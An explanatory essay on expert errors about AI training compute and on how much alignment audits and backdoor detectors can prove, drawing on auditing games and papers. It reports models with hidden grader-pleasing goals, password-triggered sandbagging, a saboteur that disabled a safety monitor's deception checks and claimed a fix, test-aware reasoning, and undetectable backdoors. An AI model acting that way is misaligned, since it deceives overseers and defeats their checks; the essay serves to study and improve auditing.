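Epoch labels each of its estimates by how uncertain it is. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the truth is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Even an estimate for a tiny training run can fall short of "confident". MedBERT's developers reported training the medical model on one V100 chip for one week, but they didn't report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch says estimates are typically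 speculative when they rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported chips and training times. If Greenblatt's calculation is speculative in this sense, the 90% range for Mythos runs from about 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations.

Remarks from an insider can narrow such a range considerably. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used this to estimate that training had taken between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵.

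### Anthropic's answer in December

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published its pretraining results in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to OpenAI's. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, also said that outsiders had typically overestimated the computation used to train Claude models. They said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that some had used far fewer. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information would hurt Anthropic somewhat competitively but thought the subject had become too important for secrecy, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

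Kaplan's charts in the same release included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Until that morning, whether the company had such a model was a concealed fact that outsiders had been guessing about.

The statement about compute is an incomplete test of experts because Kaplan and McCandlish gave an upper limit for most of the year's models but did not name the models or publish individual figures. The statement would be true whether Mythos used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as Greenblatt guessed, or 5 × 10²⁵.

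The statement doesn't directly settle Epoch's figures for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 either, because Anthropic released both models in 2025 and Kaplan and McCandlish were talking about 2026. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ operations gives Sonnet 4 about 5 × 10²⁵ and Opus 4 about 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch calls the Opus 4 figure speculative and reasoned that the true number was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. If Anthropic built its 2026 Opus 4 models on the same original training run as Opus 4, and that run used less than 10²⁶ operations, Epoch's central figure was at least 1.5 times too high, but the lower part of its range would still be possible.

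The statement does bear on a projection Epoch AI made in June 2025. Epoch extended current trends and expected around 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. Anthropic will have contributed fewer of them than its number of new models would suggest, although other laboratories may train less efficiently and exceed the threshold more often.

### How one estimate went wrong

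Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of AI hardware and model sizes on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A day after the disclosure, he explained what he now thought was wrong with that guess in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He inferred that the models under the line probably included Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could be above it.

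Nesov's original guess assumed a model with 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. The formula for counting operations, 6 × parameters × tokens, then gives 6 × 120 × (650 billion)², or about 3 × 10²⁶. He had also checked the model's size against Anthropic's prices and reported profit margins, which are a rough guide to size because larger models cost more to run.

After the disclosure, Nesov had to assume a smaller training run, but assuming a much smaller model would have caused a new problem. With a quarter of the compute and half the parameters, Opus would be so cheap to run that Anthropic's margins should have been higher than reported, unless its chips were working quite inefficiently. He therefore changed several assumptions by moderate amounts.

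| | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Efficiency of chips when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Total operations | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Equivalent number of H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |

According to the revised version, Nesov's original guess was about four times too high in operations but only twice too high in chips, because 16-bit operations take twice as long. The guess was therefore less wrong for someone who cared about Anthropic's hardware than for someone who cared about a legal threshold expressed in operations.

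Nesov's revised estimate is still a guess, because many combinations of size, data and efficiency would satisfy a limit of 10²⁶ operations and match the reported margins, and he chose one that he found plausible. But his explanation identifies the assumptions that his earlier estimate depended on, which he could do only because he had published them beforehand. He also applied the lesson to the larger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027, cutting his expectation from 6 × 10²⁷ eight-bit operations to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ sixteen-bit ones.

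A guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for a model that used 7.3 × 10²⁵ is an ordinary error by Epoch's standards, outside the range for "confident" but well inside the range for "likely". Such an error can still have large practical consequences, because laws and treaty proposals use sharp thresholds. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov was less worried, reasoning that if Fable 5 had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods could do the same with a third of the compute, a rival would still need 10²⁶.

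When Anthropic backed SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, it supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. McCandlish said the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Lawmakers who relied on outside estimates would have expected the 10²⁶ threshold to cover more Claude models than it did.

### A test result that nobody had measured

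Anthropic knew how much compute it had used but did not disclose the figure. Experts can also be wrong about a present fact that nobody is hiding, because nobody has checked it.

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. It asked them, among other things, when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it appeared to have reached that level already when the institute compared results with SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test.

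It is unclear whether the experts were wrong about the present or about the next few months. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so a version of it existed inside the company while the experts were answering, but that version may have differed from the one OpenAI released. In either case, the experts were off by at least five years.

The mistake also affected a more important judgment, the risk of a human-caused pandemic. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and said it would rise to 1.5% if AI models reached this level on the virology test. Most of the experts would have expected the higher figure to apply only in the 2030s, but by their own reasoning it applied almost immediately.

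The correction came quickly because finding the answer required only the test and access to the model, and no company had to reveal a secret. An organiser who suspects that nobody has measured a fact would often do better to pay for the measurement than to survey more experts. Outsiders could not pay for a measurement of training compute, so they had to wait for a statement from Anthropic.

### Do expert errors lean the same way?

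Kaplan and McCandlish said that public estimates of Claude's compute were typically too high, which suggests that the estimates shared a bias that averaging would not have removed.

Part of the explanation may be that experts multiply several uncertain numbers, so errors in the same direction compound. An expert who overestimates the number of chips, the training time and the utilisation by 40% each will get an answer 2.7 times too high (1.4³). Experts also borrow assumptions from one another. If ten of them assume that a laboratory gives a third of its chips to its best model, their ten answers contain only one guess about that share. Intelligence agencies had a similar problem with shared assumptions when they assessed Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

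A laboratory's total supply of chips is easier to find out than the size of any one training run, but it gives outsiders little more than an upper limit on that size unless they know how the company divides its computing. Epoch's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. If all $10 billion went on H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁷ operations, or 70 times the limit that Kaplan and McCandlish gave for most Claude models. But most of a laboratory's computing can go to serving customers, running experiments and other stages of research.

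Estimates based on test scores tend to be too high for a different reason. If a laboratory discovers a better training method, its new model scores as well as an older one that used more compute. Comparing the new model with older ones will therefore overestimate its compute, and the more efficient the laboratory, the larger the overestimate. Epoch declined to use test scores to estimate the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model, because improvements in algorithms meant that the true figure was probably lower than such an estimate.

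Epoch's own check of the method also suggests that it overestimates compute. Its researchers held out models whose compute they knew, estimated it from test scores and compared the estimates with the known values. The average error was a factor of 2.2. Of the seven comparisons that Epoch lists, five were too high and two were too low, and the typical estimate (the geometric mean) was about 1.4 times the true value. The worst estimate was for DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model designed to be cheap to train, at 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations when the true number was 10²⁴. Seven comparisons are too few to establish a general bias, especially since two of them involve the same Llama model. But one would expect the method to overestimate an unusually efficient laboratory's compute, as it did DeepSeek's, and McCandlish says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

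Experts who underestimate progress in training methods could also make the kind of mistake that the virology experts made. They will overestimate how much compute a strong model took, but underestimate what next year's models will be able to do with a given amount of compute. An organiser therefore can't correct expert answers by moving them all in the same direction.

There is no proof that this belief caused either mistake. Biologists may simply have been unfamiliar with the newest models, and Nesov, in his revision, blamed his assumptions about number formats, training data and chip efficiency. Greenblatt did not ignore better algorithms, since he attributed perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to them.

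The known errors are also a biased sample. Anthropic chose when to correct outsiders, and did so while it was arguing for a lower regulatory threshold and could show that it got more out of each computing operation than people had thought. A laboratory that had used ten times as much compute as experts thought would look wasteful if it said so, and might attract regulators' attention. Outsiders could therefore hear mostly about their overestimates, even if they underestimated other laboratories just as often.

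## How much does a clean audit prove?

Auditors can examine what outside experts have to guess at, but they still make two kinds of mistake. An audit's detection rate is the probability that it reports a problem when the problem is there. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it reports a problem when there is none. Suppose that 5% of comparable models have a certain flaw, and that an audit has a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Auditors who examined 2,000 such models would typically get these results:

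| | Audit reports a problem | Audit is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Sound models | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Total | 265 | 1,735 | 2,000 |

A clean result lowers the probability of the flaw from 5% to 1.4% (25 in 1,735), and an alarm raises it to 28% (75 in 265). Most alarms are false because sound models are much more common than flawed ones.

If someone has hidden the flaw well enough to cut the detection rate to 20%, a clean result still leaves a 4.5% probability of a flaw, so the audit has barely changed the estimate. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate), which is 0.28 for the first audit and 0.89 for the second.

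The false alarm rate has less effect on a clean result. If it rose from 10% to 50% in the first example, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would be 2.6% instead of 1.4%, although the chance after an alarm would be only 7%. The starting probability matters much more. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being flawed should still put it at 22% after the first audit comes back clean. A laboratory and its critics can therefore agree about the quality of a clean audit and still reasonably disagree about the model.

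### What 3,000 trials can rule out

Auditors can calculate part of the detection rate. If a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of trials, one trial misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

P(seen at least once) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears once in a thousand trials, 3,000 random trials give about a 95% chance of seeing it. This is modest reassurance for a popular product. A model that passed all 3,000 could still misbehave in one conversation in a thousand, or 1,000 times a day if it had a million conversations a day.

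Real trials are seldom independent. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Anthropic in which an automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. If every conversation were an independent trial, the audit would have an 88% chance of triggering a one-in-a-thousand behaviour. If conversations with the same starting instruction always turned out alike, the chance would be only 50%. Even if the audit triggers the behaviour, someone still has to notice it among the 2,100 conversations.

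The rule fails when the behaviour doesn't occur under test conditions, because *p* has to be the rate under those conditions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. If an auditor never claims to work at Anthropic, *p* is zero, and so is the chance of detecting the favouritism, however large *n* is. A backdoor with a secret trigger is the extreme case, so auditors who suspect one search for the trigger instead of relying on random trials.

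### Four teams and a hidden objective

No formula accounts for an auditor's skill or how well a flaw is hidden, so researchers have to measure detection rates on models with known flaws. They do this in auditing games, in which one team gives a model a flaw and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. A reward model is an automated grader that scores a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the errors, and it began to exploit the other five too. This suggested that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing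 the graders, not just 47 separate habits. They also trained it to keep the objective secret.

| Team | What it could examine | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but without sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | The model's answers only | More than 70 | No |

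Team 3 managed without sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break down the activity inside a model into parts people can interpret. It questioned the model and searched the training data, and in practice never looked inside the model. Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, had roughly the access of an external auditor and identified fewer than 15% of the model's related behaviours.

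The difference between Teams 3 and 4 suggests that access to the training data decided the game's outcome. The invented documents made up only 0.01% of the text that the first three teams received, but they explicitly described the model's objective. One of the two ways Team 3 found them was by searching for the name Carlos Mendoza, which the AI that wrote the documents happened to keep reusing. Natural training data might never describe a model's objective, so access to it could help much less in a real audit.

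Three successes in four attempts give an estimated detection rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 19% to 99%. That range includes both detection rates from the opening example, so we can't tell from the game whether a clean result should leave a probability of 1.4% or 4.5%. Estimating a rate near 75% to within ten percentage points would take about 72 independent audits.

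The number of teams was partly an accident. Anthropic had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but a member in New York solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most of the team's Californian members were awake, so the organisers split the team in two. With the original plan, the score would have been two out of three, which is compatible with success rates from 9% to 99%.

All four teams also studied the same flawed model, so their results show how hard one particular flaw was to find. They don't provide a false alarm rate, because no team audited a sound model.

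### Sound models that look suspicious

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI, that included sound models. The game was about "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance that could make a dangerous model appear harmless in tests. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the input contained a kind of password. The team also gave some of the models odd habits to mislead the auditors.

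The auditors first had 160 person-hours to study test transcripts, question the models and look at their internal activity. They then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be underperforming.

| Model | What it really was | Without training it | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
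| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but switched languages mid-answer | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, but a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the auditors raised false alarms about all three sound models and cleared only Cedar, which was underperforming. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their average Brier score was 0.63, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The rules may have encouraged extreme answers, since winning required an answer of at least 90% on every underperforming model. Their correct alarm about Oak rested partly on a mistake, because they were most suspicious of its results on a set of reasoning problems where it was not underperforming.

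Cedar was hard to catch because its makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it miscounted in much the same way as the weaker model.

Training exposed Cedar in the second phase, when its scores rose sharply after a single example of a correct solution. The same method later restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but the auditors ran out of time before trying it on Oak's hacking tests. The method also improved some sound models. Baobab gained ten percentage points on a set of hard science questions, which kept the auditors suspicious of it.

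Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to measure capability could train every model on a correct example and retest it, without identifying which ones had been underperforming. This would not show whether a model is deceptive, and it would be difficult for open-ended work with no correct answer to demonstrate.

This game had only two flawed and three sound models, so it cannot establish rates any more precisely than the previous one. It does show that a skilled team can do worse than chance when someone has designed the sound models to look flawed. Models that weren't built for a game also have odd behaviors, though nobody chose those behaviors to confuse an auditor.

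### Saboteurs that don't hide

Treutlein and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit would catch an obvious problem. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to evade an audit. When one was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it switched off the monitor's checks for deception and reported that the problem was fixed. Two other versions were benign.

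A human auditor had two hours to review the material from the 2,100 automated conversations and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two benign models. But the automated auditor's own summaries and scores revealed only one saboteur. It had detected sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence was missing from its summaries of thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other kinds of misbehaviour. The human found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

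An audit with a perfect score on five models could still have a detection rate as low as 29% and a false alarm rate as high as 84%. The test was worth running anyway, because an audit that missed saboteurs this careless would be nearly useless against careful ones. Passing it supports only the narrow claim that current Claude models are probably not sabotaging Anthropic openly.

### Sabotage by an expert

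A game from November 2026 comes closer to measuring both error rates. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell if a future AI system had corrupted its research. A human expert played the AI. The expert ran ten new experiments honestly, then repeated them aiming for a wrong conclusion, producing twelve sabotaged versions.

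Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits of these projects. They had the code, the final report and a log of the work. They could also use AI assistants and run their own experiments. They had 90 minutes of active work for each audit, and they knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

The auditors' suspicions were only slightly better than guesses. In a pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the auditor of the sabotaged project was more suspicious 59% of the time (confidence interval 37% to 77%). The error rates depend on how much suspicion counts as an alarm. The last two columns of this table apply the measured rates to a flaw with a base rate of 5%.

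| Suspicion needed for an alarm | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 51% | 31% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| 30% | 82% | 73% | 3.4% | 5.6% |

At the threshold that gave a detection rate of 82%, the auditors also accused nearly three quarters of the honest projects, so a clean result hardly became more reassuring. An organisation that advertises how many planted flaws its auditors catch should therefore also publish their false alarm rate.

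Auditors also had to explain how each project had been sabotaged. They fully identified the method in 17% of their opportunities and missed it completely in 74%. In one project with several planted flaws, four of the five auditors fully identified one serious flaw, but all five missed two others. Fixing what an audit finds can therefore leave much of the sabotage in place.

Adding auditors or repeating audits helps less when auditors tend to miss the same flaws. At least one auditor fully identified 14 of the 33 methods of sabotage, or 42%. The share would have been over half if every method had been equally easy to find and auditors had missed them independently. But auditors repeatedly found the same ones, and no one found 16 of the methods. In the opening example, a second clean audit would lower the probability from 1.4% to 0.4% if its errors were independent of the first's, but would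 leave it at 1.4% if the second team would miss exactly what the first team missed.

The average detection rate may also overstate how often auditors would catch a saboteur who can choose how to attack. Before seeing any audits, the expert rated how easy each act of sabotage would be to catch. No human or AI auditor identified any part of the two attacks that the expert rated hardest. The auditors were no less suspicious of those projects overall, although two attacks are too few to say much. A real saboteur who could tell which attacks are hard to catch would use only those.

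### Automated auditors

AI auditors make larger tests possible because researchers can restart them repeatedly from the same point, while a human who has learned the answer cannot play the same game again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single AI agent solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the conversations it produced.

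Newer models are better at this work. In Shenoy and colleagues' game, Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the sabotage methods and GPT-6 Astra 26%, compared with 17% for humans, even though the models could not run experiments. Both models also separated sabotaged from honest projects better than the humans did, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Detection rates for automated auditors and for the models they examine will go out of date quickly.

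AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' test suite, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined each one 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. One technique meant to make the models more honest lowered it to 22%. Models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following false leads.

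How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded only 22% of the time with models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training. With a base rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a clean result would leave a 2.8% probability that a model in the first group has the behaviour, and 4.4% for one in the second.

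That false alarm rate is an assumption, because AuditBench does not measure one. Every model in the suite has a hidden behaviour, and the agent could make ten guesses and succeed if any was right. A real auditor who listed ten suspicions about every model would raise many false alarms. Hundreds of repeated runs give a fairly precise success rate, but only for this agent on these 14 behaviours.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

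All of these rates come from deliberately planted flaws. Nobody knows what share of natural flaws an audit would find, because researchers only know about the ones that someone has found.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them with a short period of extra training, which can leave recognisable traces inside the model, whereas a natural flaw may develop gradually from many parts of the training data. In Marks and colleagues' game, the training data included a written description of the planted objective. If natural flaws are harder to find, the measured detection rates overstate how often audits would catch them, and a clean audit is weaker evidence than those rates suggest.

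Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones. Marks and colleagues trained their model to keep its flaw secret, but a model with a natural flaw might not tend to hide it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform. Auditors might be able to read that reasoning. Cedar and Oak didn't need to reason about it because their makers had trained them directly to underperform.

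Recent experiments suggest that the training method can make an audit more or less likely to find a hidden flaw. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that acquired the same harmless quirks through different kinds of training. (A "model organism" is what researchers call a model with a planted flaw.) The training method strongly affected how easily tools for looking inside the models revealed a quirk, even though the researchers had tried to make the quirk appear equally often across the models.

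*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) offers a partial explanation: planting a flaw often damages the rest of the model. The researchers took 80 published models with hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car, and planted the same rules again with a gentler method. The original models had become worse at conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from an ordinary model's. When the gentler method restored more of a model's general ability, one common tool for reading its internal activity also tended to recover more of the hidden rule. The damage had apparently made these flaws harder to find with that tool. In other models, training on invented documents left internal traces that revealed the documents' subject.

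Auditors reply that they can check their answers only when the flaw is already known, so the remedy is to plant better flaws. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted flaw is still as capable as the original and that its outputs and internal activity still look natural. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on flaws planted in many different ways, since nobody knows which planted flaws most resemble those of future models. Auditors have also found behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's agents, for instance, helped to discover that Claude 4 models tend to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state in long conversations.

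That last argument shows that audits find some natural behaviours, but it gives no detection rate, because nobody can count the ones they missed. The case for planting more varied flaws is stronger. Testing auditors on varied flaws can't produce one correct rate, but it can show how widely the rate varies, and a reader can then work out what a clean result would mean at both ends of the range. For a deliberately concealed flaw, the lower end is the safer assumption. Who planted the flaws also matters, because a laboratory that tests its own auditors decides how hard the test will be.

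### Models that recognise a test

A detection rate can also be too high because the planted flaw shows up during tests and a natural one might not. One of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' game received an order to release another AI model without permission. Before refusing, it considered in its written reasoning whether the situation was "real or a test" and noted that refusing might earn it more freedom for later sabotage. The auditors could still catch it because it had written down its goal, but they would have had much less evidence if it had behaved well without writing out its reasons.

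Suppose an audit normally catches a flaw 75% of the time, but the flawed model recognises 73% of audits and behaves well throughout them. The detection rate falls to 20%, the lower figure from the opening example. If the model instead recognises nine in ten individual trials, a behaviour that would appear once in a thousand trials appears once in ten thousand. By the sampling rule, the chance of seeing it in 3,000 trials then drops from 95% to 26%. Ten times as many trials would make up the difference, but only if the model still mistook some of them for ordinary use.

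A clean result therefore deserves less weight if the audit is easy to tell apart from real use, even if the same audit finds most planted flaws. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a measure of this for its automated audits, called "realism win rate". Treutlein and colleagues leave saboteurs that notice tests to future work, so their perfect score is weak evidence of how the audit would do against one.

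Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 follows the same logic, arguing from prior expectations about the model, the findings of an audit, and the model's inability to undermine that audit. The prior expectations supply a base rate, and the detection rate would fall sharply if the model could undermine the audit.

Suppose a model has a 1% prior chance of having a dangerous hidden goal, and audits have a 10% false alarm rate. A clean audit lowers that chance to 0.3% if audits detect such goals 75% of the time, but only to 0.9% if they detect them 20% of the time. In the second case, almost all the reassurance comes from the prior expectations. Anthropic bases its prior expectations partly on its experience with earlier models. If that experience consists largely of clean audits that could have missed the same kind of flaw, a long run of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

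## Can anyone tell whether a model has a backdoor?

Random testing is a poor way to find backdoors because testers may never try the one input that sets them off. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a language model that has had a harmless backdoor since its original training. A sequence of nine Latin tokens makes it switch from English to French. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁵ possible sequences of nine, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10²⁸ years. Testers would probably find a one-in-a-thousand fault within 3,000 random trials, but they would almost certainly miss a trigger like this one.

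Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or garbled triggers often set off a backdoor too, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. In those models, trying each of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary once would set off the backdoor. The tester would still have to notice, which is easy if the model starts writing French but hard if it writes working code with one subtle security flaw.

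### Queries, weights and training data

| Access | What an examiner can do | What can defeat the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Try inputs and watch for odd answers | The trigger never comes up |
| Weights | Look for statistical anomalies, compare with a clean version, work backwards to likely triggers | A very large model, or an unfamiliar kind of backdoor |
| Training data | Search for the examples that taught the behaviour | The attacker didn't use the training data |

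An outsider who can only query the model has to guess an input close to the trigger. An expert with the weights can instead compute which inputs would push the model toward suspicious behaviour. The training data may contain the trigger, much as the data in Marks and colleagues' auditing game contained a description of the hidden objective. But an attacker can also add a backdoor by altering the weights after training, in which case the training data will contain no trace of it.

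Few people outside a laboratory see the training data, so most detection research assumes access to the weights alone. But the theory also covers examiners who have both the weights and the training data.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. An honest company would return a classifier *h*, but a dishonest one could return a different classifier, *h′*, and keep a secret key. With the key, it could reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

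The backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in a feasible time satisfies:

P(test reports a backdoor, given *h′*) − P(test reports a backdoor, given *h*) ≈ 0

A running time is "feasible" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false alarm rate. If the two rates are equal, neither a clean result nor an alarm is evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

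Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the examiner may see. The first applies to any classifier, but only when the examiner can only send queries. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Only inputs with a valid digital signature trigger the backdoor, and nobody can forge a signature without the key. Even an examiner who has the weights cannot find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. But that examiner might spot the part of the model that checks signatures, and so know that there is a backdoor without being able to trigger it.

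The second result is stronger, because the backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner who has the full weights and the training data. But it covers only two simple kinds of network, one built on random Fourier features and the other on a single hidden layer of ReLUs. Both start from a layer of random numbers, which the attacker replaces with numbers that only look random. Telling the difference would require solving problems that cryptographers and computer scientists believe are infeasible. For the first kind of network, the problem is finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. For the second, it is sparse principal component analysis, whose difficulty is based on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a tightly connected group hidden in a random graph.

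Language models are very different from these networks. They have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, whereas the second result depends on random numbers that training doesn't change. Goldwasser and colleagues call that result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They summarize their findings by calling the detection of backdoors in classifiers "impossible", which is true of backdoors built in these ways but not of backdoors in general. They suggest that an attacker who poisons the training data would probably leave statistical traces. Most of the language-model backdoors that researchers have tried to detect come from training on poisoned data.

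The theorem rules out a scanner that could certify every possible classifier as clean. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore look for ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. The bank could add random noise to each application and average the answers, which works if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, though too much noise would also spoil the honest decisions. It could also supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company ran the agreed training program. Retraining the model a little is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that the usual training method no longer changes it.

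### The TrojAI programme

In 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI to find out how well detection works in practice. Research teams submitted detection programs, and testers ran them on secret collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two approaches that did best.

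Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the examiner has other clean and backdoored models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion starts from suspicious behaviour and searches for an input that would cause it. It needs much more computing, but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

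Four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on one set of language models from 2024. The score is a common measure, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Every trigger in those models worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the score fell to roughly 0.5 in the worst case.

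An unreliable trigger may be enough for an attacker. If a trigger works 30% of the time and attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. But weak triggers don't always defeat detectors. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05.

Detectors also tended to overfit the models they were trained on. Many were very sensitive to details such as how fast and for how long a model had been trained, which someone examining another person's model may not know. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as an unsolved problem.

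False alarms also persisted, partly because clean models develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A model that has seen cows only on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". They make it harder to define success for a detector, since a user might want to know about such a weakness even though nobody planted it.

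### Scanners for language models

In 2024 Anthropic published its "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which models behaved normally until the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor. The models became a standard test for detectors.

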